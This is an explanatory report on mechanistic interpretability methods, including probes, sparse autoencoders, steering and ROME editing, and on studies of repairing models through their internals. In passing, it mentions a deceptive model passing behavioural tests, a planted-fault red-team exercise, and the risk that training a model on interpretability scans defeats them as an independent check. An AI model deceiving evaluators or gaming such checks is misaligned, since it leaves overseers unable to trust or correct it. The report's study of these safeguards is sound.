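# The limits of correcting AI models by analysing their internals

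## How researchers look inside a model and try to correct it

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant. The finished model can write, translate and program, but nobody wrote the rules it follows. So when it invents a citation or agrees with a user who is wrong, there is no line of code for an engineer to correct.

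Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such networks, and mechanistic interpretability does this by studying their internal computations. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, try to work out what some of them represent, and trace how they lead to the answer. Many researchers also want to use this work to correct faults. If they can find where in the model a fault arises, they may be able to fix it there without retraining the whole model.

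### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer and usually written h. The number of dimensions, which is the length of this list, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

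Transformers are convenient to study because their layers add to this list and do not replace it. The model first looks up a starting vector for the token, the embedding. The first layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The second layer does the same with the new sum, and so on up the stack. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. If x is the state of the stream on entering a layer, the layer performs two additions, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write like this (they leave out a rescaling step):

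x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The final state is therefore the sum of the embedding and every block's contribution, and a researcher can examine how much each one added to a given logit. Whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this by reading some information and writing out its negative. Anyone who runs the model can also add a vector at any layer, and the later layers process it by the same arithmetic as everything else in the stream.

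### Why a direction can stand for a concept

The individual entries of h are unlikely to represent concepts. If the residual stream space is rotated, and the matrices that read from it and write to it are rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so no axis is special. Researchers therefore look for directions, fixed vectors along which activations move as a concept becomes more or less present.

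The best-known hint that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space came from word vectors in the early 2010s. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that a single vector represented the difference between male and female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from these results to its present form. The early arithmetic was less reliable than the king and queen example suggests. One set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on analogies of this kind but under 30% on a larger collection of them.

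Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the hypothesis into formulas, and in doing so they separate two claims that people tend to run together. The first is about storage. The activation is a weighted sum,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text and aᵢ is the vector that stands for it. The second claim is about getting a concept back out. For each concept there is a reading vector bᵢ whose dot product with h (multiply entry by entry, then add up) comes close to zᵢ. Putting the sum into the dot product gives

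bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum, over all other concepts j, of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

A good reading vector bᵢ makes bᵢ·aᵢ equal to 1 and every other bᵢ·aⱼ nearly 0. Whatever remains of the other terms is interference. For example, the reading for "cat" rises slightly because the text is happy. To avoid this, the reading vector for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the storage vector for "happy", but the two storage vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. The vector that best detects a concept can therefore differ from the vector that best adds it, which matters when someone wants to change the concept as well as detect it.

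Interference also arises because a model that writes about many subjects needs far more concepts than it has dimensions, and it can fit them in only by letting their vectors overlap, which is called superposition. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of the m concepts are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every concept by dot product with a small error, and that not many fewer would suffice. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

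In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation of why training would favour directions. They built a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts govern the next token, and showed that the standard training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) together lead to concepts being represented linearly. Some of their predictions held in Meta's LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only the last layer, while much probing and steering takes place in the middle layers.

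Some concepts are not represented along a line. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week form a circle. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, therefore looks false. Most of the methods below rely only on the weak version, that some concepts are directions, which is hard to refute.

### Methods for reading activations

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a classifier with one weight per dimension:

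p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A researcher collects texts with known labels, say French and not French, saves h for each at one layer, and fits the vector w and the number b so that p is near 1 for French and near 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Whether a probe succeeds can depend on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and probed it for the state of the board. Probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth layer of the same model.

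A probe finds only what someone thought to label. The sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a long dictionary:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε

Here each dᵢ is a dictionary vector, or feature, and fᵢ is its strength on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. The dictionary has many more features than h has dimensions. The last term, ε, is the error, the part of the activation that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training minimises ‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between accuracy and using few features. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels the features, but not the error, by looking at the texts on which each feature is strongest.

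Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation, whereas the two previous methods only observe it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this layer by layer maps where the answer comes from. Finding the layers, components or directions that produce a behaviour is called localisation. The choice of prompts determines what the map can show. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model handles language instead, and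 would miss where it handles the landmark.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose a component C activates only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still activates C. A researcher who runs only one kind of test can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

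An attribution graph combines features with cause and effect for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks by means of features. For a given prompt they then hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the imitation gets wrong, so that the substitute gives the same output as the original. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

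A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

that is, the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes it, typically to a tenth of the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.

In one of their examples, the model receives the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each of these feeds features that promote the word's initial in the right position, and those feed a feature for saying "DAG". A connected set of parts that carries out one task, like this one, is called a circuit. The researchers tested the circuit by reversing the sign of the features for one word at a time in the real model, and the features for that word's initial weakened,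 as expected from the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for popular open models, says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

### Methods for making a change

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. To get the vector v, researchers often average h over texts that show a trait and subtract its average over matched texts that do not. The vector can also be a dictionary vector from a sparse autoencoder. Steering, like probing, assumes that the strength of a concept is the length of the activation's projection onto a direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) identifies this assumption as the basis of most steering methods. When a concept is linear, steering raises its log-probability linearly,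 according to work cited in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). For other concepts the effect is harder to predict, though *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) holds that steering often works even when a concept only partly fits the linear assumption.

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity. The crudest form sets a component's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over many texts, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. To ablate a direction v from an activation vector h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along v: h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v))v. They use ablation both to see what breaks and to suppress a behaviour.

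Steering and ablation of activations last only as long as someone applies them. Editing weights is permanent. Zhang and colleagues describe the general recipe: choose a small set of weights W that localisation has pointed to, freeze the rest, and repeat the step

W_new = W − η∇L

where L measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour on a set of examples, ∇L is the slope of L with respect to those weights, and η is the size of the step.

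The least direct way to correct a model is to change its training. Researchers may use an analysis of the model's internals to decide which examples to remove or add, or what to include in the training objective. The analysis only guides these choices, and ordinary training then changes the model.

### A worked example in two dimensions

If an activation has just two entries, h = (1, 2), and a probe for "the reply will be in French" has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −2, the sum is 2×1 − 1×2 − 2 = −2. Applying the sigmoid gives σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, so the probe's prediction is "not French".

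Steering with v = (1, −1) and α = 1 changes the activation to (1, 2) + (1, −1) = (2, 1). The sum becomes 2×2 − 1×1 − 2 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the reading flips.

Suppose a second probe, for "the text is formal", has weights (1, 1) and b = −4. On the original activation it gives 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and σ(−1) = 0.27. After the steering step it gives 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, the same as before, because v is at right angles to the probe's weights. Steering along the French probe's own weights, (2, −1), would instead give h′ = (3, 1). This would raise the French reading further, to σ(3) = 0.95, but would also raise the formality reading to σ(0) = 0.50.

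| Operation | Activation | French | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Add (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Add (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ablate (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In the last row, ablating the "French" direction raises the French reading because the original activation had a negative amount of that direction (h·v = 1 − 2 = −1). Ablation sets that amount to zero, which here means adding half of v, since v·v = 2.

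A sparse autoencoder would describe the same activation differently. In this example, its dictionary is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = (0, 0) and λ = 0.5. Strengths of 1, 2 and 0 reproduce h exactly, with a loss of 0 + 0.5×3 = 1.5. Strengths of 0, 0 and 2 give (1.2, 1.6), which leaves the error ε = (−0.2, 0.4). The squared length of that error is 0.2, so the loss is 0.2 + 0.5×2 = 1.2. The training objective therefore favours the second description, which uses fewer dictionary entries but is slightly wrong.

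These calculations cover only the readings. Whether the model then writes French depends on what its later layers do with the altered activation, and researchers have to run the model to find out.

### The case for repair

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of the hope that developers can find and correct a model's faults by examining its internals. Amodei starts from the opacity of AI systems, which developers grow more than they build. Because nobody can see how a model works, nobody can rule out that it will deceive its users or reveal dangerous knowledge in response to an unforeseen prompt. Testing its behaviour does not solve the problem, since a deceptive model would try to pass; Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He proposes something like an MRI scan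 for AI. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, treat it with the usual training techniques, and scan it again, as a doctor follows the progress of a disease.

The essay's evidence that this is within reach comes mostly from Anthropic's own work. Its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to label them. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had also traced circuits, such as the one that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". In one exercise, a "red team" deliberately planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" worked out what was wrong, some using interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledges that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, and that there is "still a gap from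 abstract theory to practical value". But he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and reports that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei advises great hesitation about training production models directly to produce good scan readings. The scan is valuable as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the student has not seen, and training on its readings would remove that independence. He warns that even consulting the scan too often during one training run would partly undermine it.

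Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that some faults persist or get worse as models grow, including hallucination (confident invention), bias and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Ordinary evaluation can detect these failures but cannot locate their source, and retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new flaws. If researchers can identify the components responsible, they can change those and leave the rest alone. This would allow something like routine maintenance, with bug fixes, policy updates and quick responses to new failures. As precedents, they cite weight editing, steering, and a robot-learning project that matched the best results with 33% of the original data by analysing which training examples helped or hurt.

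They too say that such interventions are "not yet fully practical", and they blame much of this on how research in the field is judged, because interpretability papers can succeed without showing any practical use. They propose a set of tests for methods that change a model's output. A method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning (a further round of ordinary training). Intervening on the parts it identifies should have the predicted effect and leave unrelated abilities intact, and its findings should carry over to other models and settings.

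Together, the two texts describe the steps from reading a model's internals to repairing the model. Eight things must be true for all the steps to work.

1. The model acts on what researchers can read from it. If a probe finds in a medical model's activations that a case is an emergency, that information also helps to determine the advice the model gives.

2. Engineers can change a behaviour where the model computes it. Localisation then tells them where to steer, ablate or edit, as a scan tells a surgeon where to cut.

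3. The change does only what its makers intended. The formality reading in the example above stays where it was, and so do the model's other abilities.

4. The explanation covers enough. The features that have no label yet, the error terms and the pruned arrows do not contain the part that matters for the fault.

5. The explanation is not an artefact of the method. It describes the model, and would not have come out just as convincing from the researcher's choice of prompts, dictionary or metric.

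6. Explanations that models produce are accurate. No human team can label 30 million features by hand, so the programme needs AI systems to describe what goes on inside a network, whether another model's or their own.

7. A diagnosis can become a lasting change. Someone can turn the finding into new weights, new data or a new objective, and the fault stays away when no one is steering. On Amodei's view this should happen without training on the scan itself.

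8. All this is feasible on frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at a given time. The methods have to work at that size and at a bearable cost, and the people who use them need access to the weights and activations, which the companies that own such models mostly keep to themselves.

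## Information a model contains but does not act on

Information is *decodable* if a probe trained on labelled examples can recover it from a model's activations. For example, a probe might separate emergencies from routine cases in a medical model. To repair the model, the information must also be *used* and *controllable*. It is used if the model would give different advice without it, which researchers test with ablation or activation patching. It is controllable if an engineer can increase its influence so that the model reports emergencies it had overlooked. Researchers test this by steering the model and comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size to its activations.

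### What a successful probe shows

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task from its labels instead of reading the answer from the network's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 labels. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo cannot represent a random label, so a probe that does well on this control task must have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

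A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was about as accurate on parts of speech, but it could have learned nearly everything by itself. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of this literature, Belinkov (2021) adds that probes can decode a good deal even from random features, so a raw score means little without a baseline.

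A selective probe still shows only that the information can be decoded. Activations are computed from the text and may contain much information that the network never needs. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites two papers from 2021 on this problem. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that a model does not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

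### The clinical triage study

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tried to use information decoded from models' internals to correct the models' medical advice. They assembled 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide, and that 256 were benign. Two models wrote free-text advice on each case. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose model, while Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose values a user can set by hand. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

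Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, and Steerling detected 51 (35%). Basu and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen's activations, averaged over all tokens of a case. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

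Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points "between what the model knows and what it does", which they calculate by subtracting the sensitivity of Qwen's replies (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%). The two measures are not directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases at any threshold for raising an alarm, while sensitivity depends on the threshold. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly and Qwen's replies were right on 281, a gap of 26 points.

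Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of making the models report the hazards the models had missed. In Steerling, they overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and held its 20 most hazard-related features at their average value in detected cases, or at twice that. The other two interventions are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scale the result to unit length, and add it to the last token's activation. Basu and colleagues call the one at layer 22 activation patching and the one at layer 23 steering with a "truthfulness separator vector", but in this report's terms both are steering.

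| Intervention | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 broken |
| Qwen: SAE features, either strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 broken |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 broken |
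| Qwen: vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases that physicians wrote. Surprisingly, the most effective change to the hazard concepts was switching them off, but switching off random concepts corrected more errors. After the random change, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. Its new answers therefore depended little on its old ones, and the change seems to have disrupted the model rather than repaired it.

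Only the vector at layer 23 beat a random control. At α = 5 it had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random vector of the same length corrected 3 errors and introduced 9 new ones. The best result came at α = 10, but it still left 60 of the 79 errors in place, and the computing budget ran out before the control could be run at that strength. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably use knowledge of a model's internals to correct its errors.

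### How far the triage result can be trusted

Some hazards were wrongly counted as missed because the phrase list included "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Qwen often used the second phrase because its prompt came from a care coordinator. With a better list, Basu and colleagues count 105 detected hazards, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" cases already had suitable advice. They argue that the flaw doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally. This is doubtful for the two vectors, because they built those vectors from the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases, which was partly a difference in phrasing. They also tested the vectors on the hazards they had used to build them, and left out the 256 benign cases, so the comparison can't show whether the vectors cause false alarms.

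The sparse autoencoder was a poor one. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active per token, which is not very sparse for an activation with only 3,584 dimensions. With 3,695 features statistically associated with hazards, the top 20 probably did not isolate anything. It is also odd that the effects were exactly zero. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But they were replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally alter at least a few replies, so a fault in the intervention could also explain the zeros.

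Steering with features from better dictionaries can change a model's behaviour. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a feature from a publicly released autoencoder to Llama 3 8B. This raised the share of safe replies to malicious prompts from 74% to 92%, a larger increase than with any other steering method they tried. But adding truth-related features from the same release lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test.

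A more serious doubt is that the probe could score well by recognising where a message came from. Physicians wrote half of the 400 cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those 200 were hazards. An invented case probably reads differently from a real message. A classifier that detected only the source would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, more than Qwen's replies got right. Its AUROC would be about 0.83, because in 67% of all pairs of one hazard and one benign case, the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real, and in another 30% both have the same source and are ties, which count half.

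Differences in source can't fully explain this result, however. An AUROC of 98.2% means that the probe misordered roughly 680 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all these errors were among the 8,976 pairs within the physician-written cases, the probe would still have ranked 92% of those pairs correctly. For the 2,256 pairs within the real messages, the same reasoning guarantees only 70%. So the probe detects hazards in cases that physicians made up, but it is unclear how well it does on the messages that a deployed system would receive.

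Later studies include controls that would help here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Because position alone could predict success, the study also trains control probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes scored 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC higher on average. Shuffling hazard labels within each source would provide the same kind of control for triage. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares probes with yes/no answers about cause and effect, uses controls with matched wording to rule out surface text as the explanation.

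Most of the probe's success in the triage cases may come from vocabulary rather than from a judgement of danger that Qwen formed and then ignored. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at the lowest layer, where an activation averaged over all tokens is little more than a record of which words the text contains. Basu and colleagues did not test whether Qwen uses the hazard information, because they never removed it to see whether detection got worse. They also did not steer along the probe's direction. Their layer-23 steering vector was 60 degrees from the direction from benign to hazardous cases (a cosine of 0.50).

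The remaining findings are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Hazards can be decoded from Qwen's activations, at least in invented cases, and four fairly simple interventions on two small models corrected few or none of the errors.

### Suppressed information in a small model

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can have an ability it does not use, because Xun controlled all of the training data. Xun trained a transformer with 25.7 million weights on artificial worlds in which correlation misleads. For example, if sicker patients receive more of a drug, higher doses are correlated with worse health even if the drug helps. The model's prompt contained four observational records, which show the misleading correlation, and two records of experiments in which someone set the dose. The model then had to predict the outcome when an experimenter chooses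 the dose.

In 50 such worlds, the model got the direction of the effect right in 18, reversed it in 19 and gave a nearly flat response in 13. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompt, it was right in seven of nine worlds. This means the model could learn from the experiments, but the observations prevented it.

In August 2026 the same researcher asked whether a change to the activations could bring the ability back. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, preregistered the study, fixing the success criteria and even the wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data. The first intervention, a transplant, was a form of activation patching. Xun copied the activations of the observation tokens at layers 2 and 3 into the normal run from a run with the observations set to zero. The measure of success was

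R = (slope after transplant − original slope) / (slope with zeroed observations − original slope)

where the slope is how much the predicted outcome changes with the dose. R = 1 means that the transplant restores the whole difference. Over the 48 eligible worlds, out of 608 that Xun screened, R averaged 0.889. In a paired comparison, copying the observation tokens restored 0.563 more than copying the other tokens did, with a confidence interval of 0.393 to 0.730.

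A usable repair would need a way to detect when to intervene and something simpler to insert. Xun trained a detector, which passed its calibration tests, but on new data it fired on none of the 2,400 replies that needed correction and on about 7% of those that did not. Xun then dropped the detector and steered every time, using a vector calculated separately for each prompt by subtracting the observation tokens' average activation in the normal run from their average in the zeroed run.

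To score this, Xun fitted a line through the predictions,

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0. The unmodified model had a = 0.824 and b = 0.382, an upward pull on every answer. The preregistered target for b was 0.08 or less. Steering at half strength reduced a to 0.677 and b to 0.311. At full strength, a fell to 0.572 and b to 0.264, both 31% below their original values, so the vector mostly made every answer smaller. The model still got the sign wrong in 21 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, compared with 25 before steering.

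The transplant replaces each token's whole activation with the matching activation from the other run, while the steering vector adds the same average change to every token. If two tokens have one-number activations of 3 and 1 in the normal run and 0 and 2 in the zeroed run, the transplant produces 0 and 2. The average change is −1, so steering produces 2 and 0, which have the correct average but are wrong for both tokens.

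The transplant is also less impressive as a repair because it needs a second run on a prompt from which someone has already removed the misleading evidence. In the earlier paper, Xun found that copying the observation tokens at any layer from 0 to 6 restored at least 81% of the difference. At layer 0, this is practically the same as editing the prompt. The transplant therefore confirms that the misleading information travels through those tokens, but it does not isolate a mechanism at layers 2 and 3. A search for a small set of responsible components failed.

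Xun also tested the two interventions differently, scoring the transplant by R and the vector by b, on different worlds. Even a complete release of the suppressed ability might not have met the target for b. In the earlier paper, a second model that Xun had trained on experiments alone, with no observations to suppress the ability, had b = 0.233 on what appears to be the same set of 50 worlds. Every world in training had a positive effect, and both models had learned to expect one. The preregistered conclusion that linear directions at this site are "bounded as a whole" rests on two ways of building a vector and two strengths.

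Changing the text was more effective in this model, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found something similar with agents in a simple grid world. Replacing part of an agent's written reasoning, or inserting a single suggestion, strongly affected which action it preferred. A probe could easily read how decided the agent was from an activation, but editing that activation did not reliably change the agent's behaviour.

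### When information from probes does help

The best-known success is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They began with the same kind of mismatch as the triage study: probes inside LLaMA told true answers from false ones about 40 points more accurately than the model answered. An attention block has several heads, which work in parallel, and the researchers trained a probe on each head. They kept the heads with the best probes and shifted their outputs while the model wrote:

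a′ = a + ασv

Here v is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, scaled to unit length, and σ is the spread of the head's activations along v. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. In this case the probes found places where an intervention worked.

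A model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer, since "I have no comment" is never false. Li and colleagues reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore score answers for truthfulness and informativeness together. When they applied Li and colleagues' 2023 method to Llama 2 7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, but the share of informative answers fell from 63.0% to 54.9%.

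Their own method keeps several vectors per head. It sorts the activations for true and false answers into clusters, pairs the clusters, and picks the vector that best suits the current input. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the model from the triage study, truthful answers rose from 84.3% to 89.6% and informative ones from 86.3% to 89.6%, on questions not used to fit the vectors. Over six models, the combined score rose by an average of 34%, against 16% for the 2023 method. *REAL* (2025), which chooses the heads differently, reports a larger gain for Qwen, from 57.5% to 80.6% truthful. However, only 26% of Qwen's answers were informative at the start of that test, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. Still, Qwen can be steered towards truthful answers, so a general inability to steer the model cannot explain the poor triage results.

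*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to change the behaviour of one model, Gemma 2 2B, of which one succeeded. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped its answer in code marks. A single direction in the model's activations separated wrapped from clean answers, and adding it removed the wrapping in every test. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The failed attempt involved questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished invented from real names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of name made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

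Galeone and colleagues used the output weights for words like "cannot" to build the direction that did produce refusals. It was about 83 degrees away from a direction that detected invented names. Rotating the detecting direction by 15 degrees towards the refusing one raised refusals from 13% to 60% on the harder invented questions, which used plausible names such as the "Treaty of Valmora", and the model wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions. The angle did not predict which behaviours could be steered. It was just as wide for the JSON format when the researchers built the two directions independently, so they had to add a direction and look at the answers to find out whether it worked.

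## Knowing where a behaviour is computed and being able to change it

Plans to repair models usually assume that changing the place where a model computes a behaviour will change the behaviour. This assumption can fail, even though everything a model does comes from its components, because localisation shows what a component contributes while the rest of the network runs normally, and a repair also depends on how the other components respond to the change. Researchers often also use the assumption in reverse, treating a successful edit as proof that they found the right place.

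### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.

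2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.

3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the activation of one token at one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

The effect of that one activation is

effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

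Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name. To test this, they devised an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the last matrix W in a feed-forward block as a memory. An input vector k stands for the subject, and the output Wk contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they average k over several texts that end in "Space Needle" and search for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris". Then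 they replace W with

W_new = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes how the block's inputs vary over ordinary text, and is included to keep the change small for other subjects. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the block now returns the new fact.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false facts. The edited model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on the original prompt, and did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits generalised best around layer 18, within the range that tracing had pointed to. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. However, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*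 (2024) reports that many causal traces lack the expected pattern, and that ROME does much worse on synonyms and on reversed statements of the same fact.

### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for each fact separately. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly, then traced each one and edited it with ROME at nine layers. If the assumption is right, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

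They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability P of the new answer, as a share of the possible rise:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

They also expressed the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovered. In their Space Needle example, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would score 0.5.

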